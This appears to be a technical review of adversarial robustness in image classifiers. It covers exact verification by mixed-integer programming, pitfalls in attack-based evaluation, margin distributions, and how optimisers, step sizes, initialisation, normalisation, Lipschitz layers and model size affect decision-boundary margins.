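### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

A verifier can determine whether any perturbation of size ε changes the class by expressing the question as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In a ReLU network, only the ReLUs need special treatment, because the weighted sums are linear and so is an l-infinity limit, which keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

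Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z can range from −1 to 3 under the permitted perturbations, and call its output h. The program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 3a, h ≤ z + (1 − a).

If a is 0, these constraints force h to be 0 and z to be at most 0. If a is 1, they force h to equal z and z to be at least 0. Together the two cases describe the ReLU exactly. A neuron whose weighted sum cannot change sign doesn't need this switch.

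The solver then minimizes the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's over the allowed perturbations. If the smallest gap is positive for every rival, the network is proven robust at this radius. If not, the solution is an adversarial example. With k switches there are up to 2^k cases, too many to check one by one. A branch-and-bound solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program and can lower the smallest gap but never raise it. If the gap is still positive, the solver can discard all the cases at once. Otherwise it splits the cases by fixing one switch at 0 or 1 and handles each half separately.

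Each verifier run gives a yes-or-no result for one radius, so finding the input margin takes a series of runs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used a form of binary search over 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399 in the l-infinity norm. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, the margin lies between those two values. They define the critical ε as the largest radius at which the verifier proves robustness.

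They did this for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, using the correctly classified images among the first 100 training and the first 100 test images. In 97% of the 2,301 cases, the final bracket was as narrow as the grid of radii allowed. In the rest, some runs hit the one-hour time limit or ran out of memory. Even for these small networks, an image took about 12 runs and nearly two hours on average, with two runs in parallel.

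Larger networks were much harder to verify. On CIFAR-10, the verifier could not settle a single radius for 19% of the test images with a small residual network and 22% with another convolutional network, both with ordinary training. For adversarially trained versions, the share was between 47% and 60%. Verification is difficult at radii close to the true margin, where proofs and counterexamples are both hard to find. So exact margins are available for small networks on simple images, while almost everything known about the margins of larger networks comes from attacks.

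### Why a weak attack makes a network look robust

Most evaluations report robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack at a fixed radius. If the attack misses an adversarial example within that radius, the image counts as robust. Search errors can therefore only raise the measured accuracy, and a change that makes the search harder can look like an improvement in the network.

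An attack can fail even when the decision boundary has not moved. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks like e^−m as the output margin m grows. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant increases m without changing any input margin. Once m is a little over 100, e^−m is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. DeepFool uses differences between scores, so it avoids this problem. Rounding, random layers and steps with no useful derivative can also make an attack fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on such effects. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

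A sound evaluation therefore has to meet several conditions:

- It states the norm, the radius and the pixel scale, and keeps perturbed images within the valid range.
- It runs iterative attacks until more steps and new starting points no longer lower the accuracy.
- It includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, and at least one attack that uses no gradients.
- It adapts the attack to any unusual component of the network.
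- It checks that accuracy falls to zero at a very large radius. If it does not, the attack is failing.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks with fixed settings and covers most of these points, but it cannot adapt to a new defence. A verifier provides the best check when it can handle the network, because the gap between the proven accuracy and the accuracy under attack shows how much remains unknown.

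Definitions of robust accuracy also differ. Bosman and colleagues leave out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, while most leaderboards count them as failures. If a network classifies 80% of images correctly and 90% of those are robust, its robust accuracy is 90% by the first definition and 72% by the second.

### One radius or a whole distribution

Two networks can rank differently by robust accuracy at different radii. For example, among 12 MNIST networks tested on training images, the network labelled "net" had a robust accuracy of 100% at a radius of 0.012, compared with 93% for "relu_4_1024". At 0.04, "net" had 49% and "relu_4_1024" had 66%. None of the tested images had a very small margin on "net", but most of its margins were small. A few images had very small margins on "relu_4_1024", but its median margin was the highest of all 12 networks.

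The distribution of critical radii contains both facts. Its cumulative curve gives the robust accuracy at every radius. Using the distribution also avoids relying on the minimum, which a single odd image can change.

Bosman and colleagues found that training and test images had similar distributions, with no statistically significant difference for any of the 12 networks. These networks are therefore fragile on training images as well as new ones. This agrees with the theory for clustered data, in which the same perturbations flip the classification of both training examples and new ones.

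They also report that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve, fits 11 of the 12 networks, and suggest it could predict the robustness of unseen images. The evidence for this is thin. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test failed to reject the log-normal shape, but with about 100 images the test detects only discrepancies of roughly 14 percentage points or more at some radius, so it provides little evidence about the most fragile few per cent of images, which matter most for safety. The pattern also did not hold for most of the convolutional networks.

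Images close to one network's boundary tend to be close to another's, but the correlation is weak. The average rank correlation between the critical radii of two networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For some pairs it was below 0.2. A large part of the fragility must come from the networks, which differed in architecture and training but learned the same task, because these correlations should be much higher if it came only from the images, for example from ambiguous digits.

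### Curves based on random noise

Another approach measures how quickly a network's errors grow as its inputs become noisier, without using the boundary. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, scaled to the spread of each input feature, and recompute the network's mean squared error on a test set. For classifiers, the error is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. They repeat this many times and record θ, the 95th percentile of the errors. They then divide θ by the error without noise and plot the result against σ to get a robustness curve.

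The method treats the network as a black box and needs no gradients. For an MNIST network with 97.9% accuracy, the error doubled at σ ≈ 0.15 when the noise affected every pixel. The whole curve closely followed a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used to describe growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

The constants d and a are the lower and upper limits, c is the point of fastest growth, and b sets the steepness of the rise. The fitted upper limit for MNIST was about 0.43, or 31 times the original error of 0.0137. A classifier that gave each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 would have an error of 0.45, so the limit corresponds roughly to a network that has lost all information about the digit.

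Levene and Harris also rank five data sets with an index that removes a and d and compares only the shapes of the curves. The unscaled curves are more informative than this ranking because the index discards the information that matters most. The index ranks a network that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year as the most robust of the five, although its error doubles at σ ≈ 0.05. A network for heart disease ranks fourth, although its error has not quite doubled even at σ = 1.

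A robustness curve cannot replace a distribution of input margins. It averages over images, which can hide a few very fragile ones, and over perturbation directions, so it gives almost no information about the worst direction.

### How far apart the classes are

Small margins would be unavoidable if images of different classes were nearly identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether they are by measuring the l-infinity distance between images of different classes in several data sets, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The two closest training images of different classes were 0.737 apart in MNIST, 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10 and 0.094 apart in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

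The minimal margin is at most half the separation, so its ceiling is 0.37 for MNIST. But the verified results above show that perturbations within a radius of 0.04, about a ninth of that ceiling, can cause the network "net" to misclassify half of the training images it had classified correctly. For CIFAR-10 the ceiling is 0.106, or 27 of the 255 steps on the usual pixel scale.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that relies mainly on AutoAttack, lists a standard wide residual network that classifies 94.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without perturbations and 0% under perturbations within a radius of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarially trained network that reaches about 74% at the same radius and about 94% without perturbations. The data and the task are the same,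 so the standard network's near-zero robustness results from how it was trained, not from classes lying too close together.

The ceiling is not necessarily easy for a good classifier to reach. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, reaches it on the training set, because a perturbation smaller than half the separation cannot bring an image closer to an example of another class than to its own original. But in pixel space this rule correctly classifies well under half of new CIFAR-10 images. Class separation shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the known images, but it doesn't show how hard it is to learn one that is also both on new images. Some errors may also be impossible to remove by training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly label only about 90% of images perturbed at this radius,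 because some perturbations make the original label wrong.

### How margins change during training

For linear classifiers without a bias, gradient descent raises the minimal margin towards its best value, though very slowly. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) measured the opposite trend in image networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The decision boundary moved closer to the images during training, and continued to do so late in training, when training and test error were already low. Adversarial training seemed able to prevent this.

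This result and that of Lyu and Li, who found that very long training made MNIST networks more robust, can both be right despite the apparent conflict. Lyu and Li trained to far lower losses than is usual, and their theory concerns the parameter-space margin, which can rise while the input margin falls. The measurements of Mickisch and colleagues are more relevant at the losses where people normally stop training. They show that standard networks are not fragile merely because training stopped slightly too early.

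The same attack can become more or less effective as the network changes during training, so a trend in measured distances could partly reflect changes in the attack's effectiveness. A falling upper bound proves that the later network has an adversarial example at the smaller distance, but it does not prove that the earlier network had none that close.

### When output margins are a guide

An output margin is much quicker to compute than an input margin. Its absolute size means little, but it can be useful for ranking images within one network.

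In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) added random noise to CIFAR-10 inputs. The predicted class changed for 5.86% of the inputs with the lowest output margins and 0.04% of those with high output margins. Images with low output margins are therefore more sensitive to random noise on average, but the test does not show that images with high output margins are safe from worst-case perturbations.

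In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if sorting images by output margin gives the same order as sorting them by input margin. They prove that this is exactly the condition under which a threshold on the output margin can separate fragile images from robust ones. The two orders can differ because the score gap shrinks at different rates for different images. For example, an image with an output margin of 2 has an input margin of 2 if its score gap shrinks by 1 per unit of distance. An image with an output margin of 3 has an input margin of only 1 if its gap shrinks by 3 per unit.

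In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many adversarially trained networks were close to margin-consistent, meaning that their input and output margins were strongly correlated. For these networks, the output margin can be used to flag vulnerable images with little computation. Some networks were not consistent enough, so Ngnawé and colleagues trained a separate predictor on their features. The findings may not hold for standard networks, because the ordinary loss does not keep the steepness similar across images. Standard networks also have very few images that are robust at common radii, which leaves few to distinguish from the vulnerable ones.

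### Why random noise does less harm

Standard image networks withstand random noise much larger than the perturbations needed to attack them, largely for the same reason that noise has little effect on a linear score in many dimensions. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 0.5 from an image with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise with a typical length of 10 is twenty times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the class, but only its component perpendicular to the boundary affects whether the image crosses. That component has a standard deviation of 10/√3,072, or about 0.18, so the noise changes the class only if it moves the image at least 2.8 standard deviations toward the boundary, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

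A tester would need about 350 random draws to expect one change of class. With noise of length 5, which is still ten times the margin, the tester would need nearly 70 million.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, a paper whose co-authors include the mathematician Desmond Higham, turn this argument into a theorem. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an input and the perturbation is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ in n dimensions, the probability of crossing is at most

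½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With the numbers above, the bound is about 1%. For a fixed ratio of ε to δ, it falls exponentially as the dimension grows. They prove similar results for boundaries of limited curvature and for data drawn from two overlapping balls. In the case of the balls, nearly every point is classified correctly and lies close to the boundary, yet random perturbations almost never move a point across it.

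Sutton and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked every image along the gradient of the loss and recorded the smallest successful perturbation. For typical pairs, the attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius several times the size of that smallest perturbation. At five times the size, only 2.57% of the images changed class in any of the draws. At ten times, 41% did. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, only 2.5% of images changed class at ten times the size for a standard 50-layer residual network, as one would expect from the images' much higher dimension.

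These networks used squared error, so the fragility of image classifiers does not depend on training with cross-entropy, a loss that is eventually determined only by the examples nearest the boundary.

The flat-boundary formula fits the CIFAR-10 results only roughly. With noise at ten times the margin, it gives each image less than one chance in 5,000 of changing class in 2,000 draws, far below the observed 41%. The attack may explain part of the discrepancy. It searched in a single direction, so it probably overstated the margins, as the similar search by Brau and colleagues did. By direct calculation, an even chance of at least one change in 2,000 draws requires noise about 16 times the true margin. An attack that overstated the margin by 60% would explain this, and the CIFAR-10 comparison above shows overstatements of about that size and larger. On ImageNet, the true margin would have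 to be less than a tenth of the attack's size for the same explanation to hold. That is less plausible, so curved boundaries probably contribute too.

Sutton and colleagues also consider classes with no gap between them, using data spread evenly over two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the boundary. In n dimensions, a typical point lies about 1/√n from the boundary, and noise of a fixed length moves it towards or away from the boundary by an amount that also shrinks as 1/√n. Because the two distances remain comparable, the probability that random noise changes the class does not vanish as n grows. If a fixed gap separates the half-balls, the noise component still shrinks but the gap does not, so random noise rarely changes the class in high dimensions. A small positive margin is therefore enough to make a network look stable in every random test, even though an attack can succeed with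 a perturbation only slightly longer than that margin.

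## Training trials: changing the optimiser, the starting weights or the architecture

Standard image networks have far smaller margins than the separation between classes allows. The optimiser, step size, starting weights and architecture can still vary when the loss, examples and labels are fixed. Researchers have varied each of these, and some of the changes move the decision boundary, though usually not far.

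### Stochastic gradient descent and adaptive optimisers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and uses the same step size for every weight. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp take relatively larger steps for weights with small derivatives.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, 2023) trained the same networks with all three optimisers on seven image data sets. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer residual network for the rest. They turned off weight decay and batch normalisation, tried a wide range of learning rates, and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. For the worst-case tests they used attacks by Croce and Hein, the developers of AutoAttack. The table gives test accuracy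 in per cent for SGD, Adam and RMSProp, in that order, averaged over three training runs. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data set | No perturbation | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 / 99.1 / 98.9 | size 1.0: 66.3 / 54.7 / 50.0 | size 0.1: 31.5 / 8.8 / 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 / 90.7 / 90.5 | size 0.2: 37.6 / 29.6 / 25.5 | size 2/255: 21.3 / 13.9 / 14.0 |
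| SVHN | 96.1 / 96.5 / 96.4 | size 0.2: 63.6 / 57.8 / 57.9 | size 2/255: 49.8 / 47.5 / 46.3 |
| Imagenette | 89.4 / 89.8 / 89.8 | size 1.0: 44.1 / 31.5 / 30.3 | size 2/255: 14.3 / 6.2 / 6.2 |

The networks are about equally accurate on clean images, but those trained with SGD are the most accurate under attack in every row. Ma and colleagues state that SGD was the most robust on all seven data sets, but their full results contain a few exceptions at the smallest perturbations. On CIFAR-100 with an l2 perturbation of size 0.1, for example, accuracy was 28.5% for SGD and 28.9% for RMSProp.

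These accuracy gaps look larger than the difference in margins that produces them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls to 29.6% at an l2 perturbation size of 0.20 for the Adam network and about 0.24, by interpolation, for the SGD network. On MNIST, the SGD network's accuracy at an l-infinity size of about 0.084 matches the Adam network's at 0.07. So SGD increases the typical margin by about a fifth over Adam. At 4/255, half the radius of the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark, all three networks are below 1% accuracy.

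A margin that grows by a fifth can change accuracy a lot at a perturbation radius near the typical margin and hardly at all at other radii. This may explain why other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) cites earlier work by the same researchers in which the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the architecture had only a minimal effect on robustness.

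Theory gives some support to SGD's advantage. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses a learning problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed to compare how well SGD and adaptive optimisers generalise. On that problem, the SGD solution is more robust than the adaptive one in both the l2 and l-infinity norms.

The optimiser also matters when a network is trained on perturbed images. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network on worst-case l-infinity perturbations. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8% with SGD, 43.9% with Muon and 39.6% with AdamW, a variant of Adam. But AdamW's accuracy on unperturbed images was also 13 points below SGD's, so it may have trained the network less well in general. Yan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the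 spectral norm of each weight matrix under Muon with weight decay. With their weight decay of 0.0005, the bound is 2,000 per layer unless the starting norm is higher. This bound is far too loose to guarantee a useful margin.

### Frequencies that the labels do not constrain

Ma and colleagues explain SGD's advantage in terms of image frequencies. A discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness to fine checkerboards. Most of the energy in natural images is in the slow patterns. When Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the patterns from the training images, accuracy on unaltered test images barely fell. The training loss therefore barely constrains how a network responds to the removed patterns.

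They then divided the patterns into ten frequency bands and added random noise to one band at a time, with the same expected size in each. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by a similar amount for all three optimisers. At higher frequencies, the noise soon stopped affecting the SGD networks, but the Adam and RMSProp networks remained sensitive to some bands, especially the middle and upper ones on CIFAR-100. These frequencies therefore account for part of the difference between the optimisers, but because the noise was random, the test does not show that worst-case perturbations use the same frequencies.

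A three-pixel image shows how an optimiser can create such a sensitivity. Suppose the middle pixel always equals the average of its two neighbours. The data then never vary along (1, −2, 1), the finest pattern that three pixels can form. Every gradient of a linear model is a linear combination of training inputs, so its middle entry is also the average of the other two, as in (3, 1, −1). Gradient descent moves along this gradient and leaves the weight on the fine pattern unchanged. Sign gradient descent, a simplified version of Adam, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves along (1, 1, −1). The middle entry is 1 but the outer entries average 0, so the step puts weight on a pattern that never occurs in the data.

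Ma and colleagues analysed this case for a linear model with squared error. Among models that fit the data perfectly, the worst-case error under l2 perturbations is proportional to ‖w‖², so any weight on an absent pattern reduces robustness without changing ordinary accuracy. In their simulation, this error was about 1.15 times as large for sign gradient descent as for gradient descent, so the weight vector was only about 7% longer. The networks differed by more, a fifth, but the simulation's three pixels leave only one unused direction, while a photograph has many. The result also assumes starting weights near zero. If the starting weight on the absent pattern were large, sign gradient descent could happen to reduce it.

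To connect the linear model to deep networks, they multiplied the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The product was smallest for SGD on all seven data sets, which fits their account, but its size doesn't predict robustness well. On CIFAR-10, it was 28.7 for Adam and 37.8 for RMSProp, yet their average accuracies under the perturbations were close, at 57.7% and 56.5%. On CIFAR-100, the product for SGD was only about 3% smaller than for the other two optimisers, but its robust accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points higher. The comparison also leaves out the output margins.

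### Larger steps

Gradient descent with a fixed step size δ can settle at a minimum only if the curvature of the loss there is less than 2/δ in every direction. Otherwise, its steps overshoot by more and more. For a linear model with squared error, the curvature depends only on the inputs, so the step size doesn't limit the weights. No step size for which training converges therefore rules out the fragile classifier x₁ + 10x₂ from the two-point example.

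In a network with a hidden layer, the curvature also depends on the weights. Nar and Sastry used this to prove their Lipschitz bound for two-layer ReLU networks with squared error, and the idea is easiest to see in a network without biases. Take a hidden neuron that contributes w ReLU(v·x) to the score, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. Over the examples that activate the neuron, the curvature is

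- Σ(v·x)² when the output weight w changes, and
- w² Σ(u·x)² when the input weights v change along a direction u of length one.

Let λ be the smallest value that Σ(u·x)² takes for any direction u. If training has converged, both λ‖v‖² and λw² are at most 2/δ. The neuron's steepness, |w|‖v‖, is then at most 2/(δλ). If no input can activate more than n neurons at once, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network satisfies

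L ≤ 2n / (δλ),

where λ is now the smallest value for any neuron. Doubling the step size halves the bound. Nar and Sastry's full version has further terms for the biases. If Δ is the gap between the lowest score in one class and the highest in the other, and the threshold lies halfway between them, every training example has an input margin of at least Δ/(2L).

Images rarely meet the requirement that the examples activating each neuron vary in every direction. Some corner pixels in MNIST are black in every training image, which makes λ zero and the bound infinite. Even when λ is positive, it may be tiny compared with the largest value of Σ(u·x)². Since convergence also limits the curvature in the direction where this sum is largest, the bound is at least n times w² times the ratio of the largest value to λ. With 100 active neurons, output weights of 0.1 and a ratio of 1,000, the bound is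 at least 1,000. If the targets for the two classes are 0 and 1, the guaranteed margin is then about 0.0005 at best. A larger step cannot improve this, because training would no longer converge.

Collecting more images of the same kind does not help either. Duplicating every example doubles λ, but it also doubles the curvature, so the largest usable step is half as long and the bound stays the same.

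The requirement is harder to meet in deeper networks, because their features tend to be low-dimensional. Training also usually departs from the theorem's assumptions, because the step size shrinks and the loss is cross-entropy, whose curvature can fall towards zero as the output margins grow. The theorem shows that a large step size can rule out some steep solutions, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of an image network's margin.

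Zimmer and Karame tested how the learning rate affects robustness, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Raising it improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%, while lowering it improved robustness to transfer-based attacks by up to 64%. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits altered images to the network and uses its outputs to find a perturbation. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another network and tries it on the target.

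Their explanation starts from the same limit on curvature. Larger steps lead to flatter minima, and they found that the loss at flatter minima also curves less as the input changes. An attacker then needs a larger perturbation. But the networks used to create transfer attacks are typically smooth too. Perturbations transfer more easily to a smooth target because its gradients are more like those of the networks used to create them.

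Only the query-based result suggests larger input margins. A network can resist transferred perturbations because its weak directions differ from those of other networks, even if its boundary is closer to the images. Query-based attacks are limited in their number of queries, so they are a weaker test than an attack with access to the network's gradients. The finding also complicates the comparison of optimisers. Ma and colleagues chose each learning rate for its validation accuracy, so part of SGD's advantage could come from the learning rate chosen for it.

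### Starting weights, width and depth

When gradient descent trains a linear model, it leaves the starting weights in unused directions unchanged, and these can noticeably reduce the margin. Suppose the inputs have 3,072 coordinates, nearly all directions are unused, and each starting weight has variance 1/3,072. The leftover part of the weight vector then has length about 1. If the useful part also has length 1, the leftover part divides every l2 margin by √2. Ma and colleagues point out that starting from zero removes the problem for a linear model.

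A ReLU network cannot start training with all its weights at zero, because the gradient for every weight would be zero and the weights would never change. It can start with small weights, so that less of their initial values remains in the unused directions after training. But Li, Pan and colleagues proved that, under conditions that include small starting weights, two-layer networks average the features of each class, which makes them fragile when a class contains many clusters. Smaller starting weights can therefore help or hurt, depending on the data.

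In *Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied how the starting weights interact with network size to affect robustness, averaged over perturbations rather than measured in the worst case. They proved that extra width improves this average robustness when a network has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, and reduces it when the network has fewer. The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. In the "lazy" regime, where the weights of a very wide network barely move during training, depth improves robustness with LeCun initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs to its neuron. Depth reduces robustness with He initialisation, which doubles that variance.

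A likely reason is that a ReLU sets about half its inputs to zero. Under LeCun initialisation, this halves the average squared signal at each layer, so after ten layers the signal and its response to a perturbation are both about 32 times smaller. He initialisation compensates for the loss. However, if the output margin shrinks by the same factor as the response, the input margin does not change, so an average change in output is not enough to show that the boundary has moved.

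Wider trained networks also tended to withstand larger perturbations in experiments. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the width from 128 to 2,048 neurons. They kept only networks that classified at least 99% of their training images correctly. For each image, they recorded the smallest radius on a grid at which an attack changed the prediction, then averaged these radii. The average rose with width and then levelled off. Convolutional networks showed the same pattern, as did MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1.

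This differs from the experiments of Vardi and colleagues, where networks with 100 and 8,000 hidden neurons were almost equally fragile. Those networks had one hidden layer and memorised random labels on nearly orthogonal inputs. On images, a wider network may also learn better features. In the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, test accuracy and the distances both rose with width, though accuracy was still only around 50%. An average distance can also rise while the distances for the most fragile images stay the same, and von Berg and colleagues include misclassified images in their average.

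### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts each signal's mean over the current batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the network uses fixed values for the mean and standard deviation, so the operation becomes linear. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies both the signal and any perturbation to it by 100, before the learned scale. Unless later weights compensate, the network becomes steeper in directions along which the data hardly vary.

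Galloway and colleagues (2019) claimed in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation reduces robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise. Accuracy under these perturbations fell by double-digit percentages on five standard data sets. Benz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Ma and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main trial for this reason, then ran a second version with it. The networks in the second version were significantly less accurate under almost all the perturbations, particularly the stronger ones, and SGD still had an advantage over Adam and RMSProp.

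Independent trials have supported the claim, at least for convolutional networks of this kind. The cause is harder to establish because normalisation also changes how quickly a network fits its data and which learning rates work, and either could affect the margin. It also changes the objective to some extent, because during training the score of each example depends on the other examples in its batch.

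### Layers that cannot amplify a perturbation

An architecture can limit steepness directly. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then so does the network, because no layer can lengthen a difference between two signals. Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value gives a linear layer a constant of 1, but the constant of the whole network can still fall well below 1. For example, one layer might multiply two coordinates by 1 and 0.5, and the next by 0.5 and 1. Each layer has a constant of 1, but together they halve every signal.

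Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste because they preserve the length of every vector. ReLU still loses length by setting negative values to zero, so many of these networks instead use an activation that sorts the signals in small groups, which preserves length because it only rearranges the numbers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews such designs, including orthogonal convolutions and versions of the transformer with a finite Lipschitz constant.

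With L = 1, the inequality between the margins becomes

input margin ≥ output margin / √2.

An image with an output margin of 0.5 is therefore safe against every l2 perturbation shorter than about 0.35. This guarantee doesn't depend on running an attack, so a weak attack cannot make the network look more robust than it is.

In principle, the Lipschitz constraint does not rule out any accurate classifier. Let the score of an input be its distance to the decision boundary, positive in one class and negative in the other. As von Berg and colleagues note, this signed distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under mild conditions and gives the same predictions as the original classifier. Its output margin equals the input margin. However, a network of limited size may not be able to represent this function, and training may not find it.

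Much of the drop in accuracy depends on how the constraint interacts with the loss. In an ordinary network, gradient descent can reduce cross-entropy by enlarging the weights. The constraint prevents this, so training has to trade the margins of some examples against those of others. The earlier line of 4,001 examples, with one odd positive example at −1, is a simple case that can be calculated directly. The boundary moves towards −1.5 if the weight is free to grow. If the score is restricted to F(x) = x − c, minimising cross-entropy puts the boundary at about −0.01, which misclassifies the odd example but leaves all the others at least 1.98 from the boundary.

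Multiplying the score by 10 before computing the loss moves the boundary to about −1.34. All the examples are now on the correct side, but the smallest margin is only 0.34. We can equally describe this multiplier as a higher limit on the Lipschitz constant or as a setting of the loss, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a Lipschitz-constrained architecture from that of the loss used to train it.

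Published results usually combine the two. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, has orthogonal layers and a loss designed to increase the margins of most examples. It classifies a little over 80% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its Lipschitz bound guarantees that about 70% remain correctly classified under any l2 perturbation of up to 36/255 (0.14). The SGD network that Ma and colleagues trained classified 90% correctly without perturbations and, by interpolation, about 55% under attacks of that size. Because attacks can overestimate robust accuracy, BRONet's advantage at this radius is probably at least 15 points, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is just under 10 points lower. The networks also differ in size and training recipe, so the architecture may not account for all of the difference.

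In the example on the line, the constraint enlarges most margins under plain cross-entropy, but BRONet's figures do not show how much of its gain on images would remain with that loss.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Some theorems limit what any training method can achieve with a network of a given size. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions has, under certain conditions, a Lipschitz constant of at least about

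√(nd/p).

For n training examples with d input dimensions, a model with about n parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d. Reducing the constant to around 1 takes about nd parameters, which is 47 million for MNIST and 154 million for CIFAR-10.

The proof compares the number of functions the model can represent with the chance that a given one fits the data. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which a smooth function takes almost the same value at nearly all inputs, as it does for Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L then fits the noise in the labels with a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For at least one to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above. The proof requires noisy labels,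 a model whose training error is below the noise level, and weights that are not extremely large.

Rescaling a classifier's scores changes its Lipschitz constant but not its boundary, so von Berg and colleagues instead used the average distance from an input to the boundary. They proved that if a classifier fits noisy training labels better than the best classifier of its kind can predict new ones, this average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), apart from a small term that does not depend on p. Such a classifier therefore again needs about nd parameters to have a large average distance. They proved a similar result for the average output margin divided by L.

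Isoperimetry limits what this means for classification, because the signed distance to the boundary is a smooth function and is therefore almost the same for nearly all inputs. If the average distance is large, nearly all inputs must lie on one side. For example, if inputs have 784 dimensions and length about 1, and the average distance is 0.5, direct calculation from Von Berg and colleagues' definition of isoperimetry, with its constant set to 1, shows that the classifier assigns fewer than one new input in 10²⁸ to the rarer class. It may fit every training example by enclosing each example of one class in its own small region, but it would be useless on new data with two equally common classes. Von Berg and colleagues mention that their framework extends to mixtures of such distributions, which are more relevant to images because different classes can then occupy separate regions.

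The experiments do not test the threshold of nd parameters, because the largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network had about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of nd. The average distance had already levelled off by that size. The theorem shows only that nd parameters are necessary, so gradient descent may still reach a fragile solution in a network with many more.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network with about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify N training examples of dimension d if the classes are well separated. Robustly classifying new examples can require a network whose size is exponential in d, even if a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly.

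The construction starts with a grid of points on the plane where the last coordinate is 1/2. Each point is moved a tiny distance above or below the plane, and its side determines its class. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right, but a tiny perturbation can change its output. Points of different classes are still far apart, because neighbouring grid points are. A robust classifier therefore cannot rely on the last coordinate and has to store the class of each grid point. The number of grid points is exponential in the dimension d, and the classes can follow any pattern, so a robust network needs exponentially many parameters to classify most of the points correctly. If the classes are 0.2 apart in 784 dimensions, the lower bound is of order 10⁹¹ parameters.

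The bound applies to the hardest pattern of classes, which images may not resemble. On the grid, more parameters would not be enough anyway, because no realistic training set could show the class of every point. Li, Jin and colleagues also consider data on a curved surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. The required network size can still be exponential, but in k instead of d. In this setting they allow only perturbations that stay on the surface, whereas many of the fragile classifiers in earlier examples fail when a perturbation moves the input off it.

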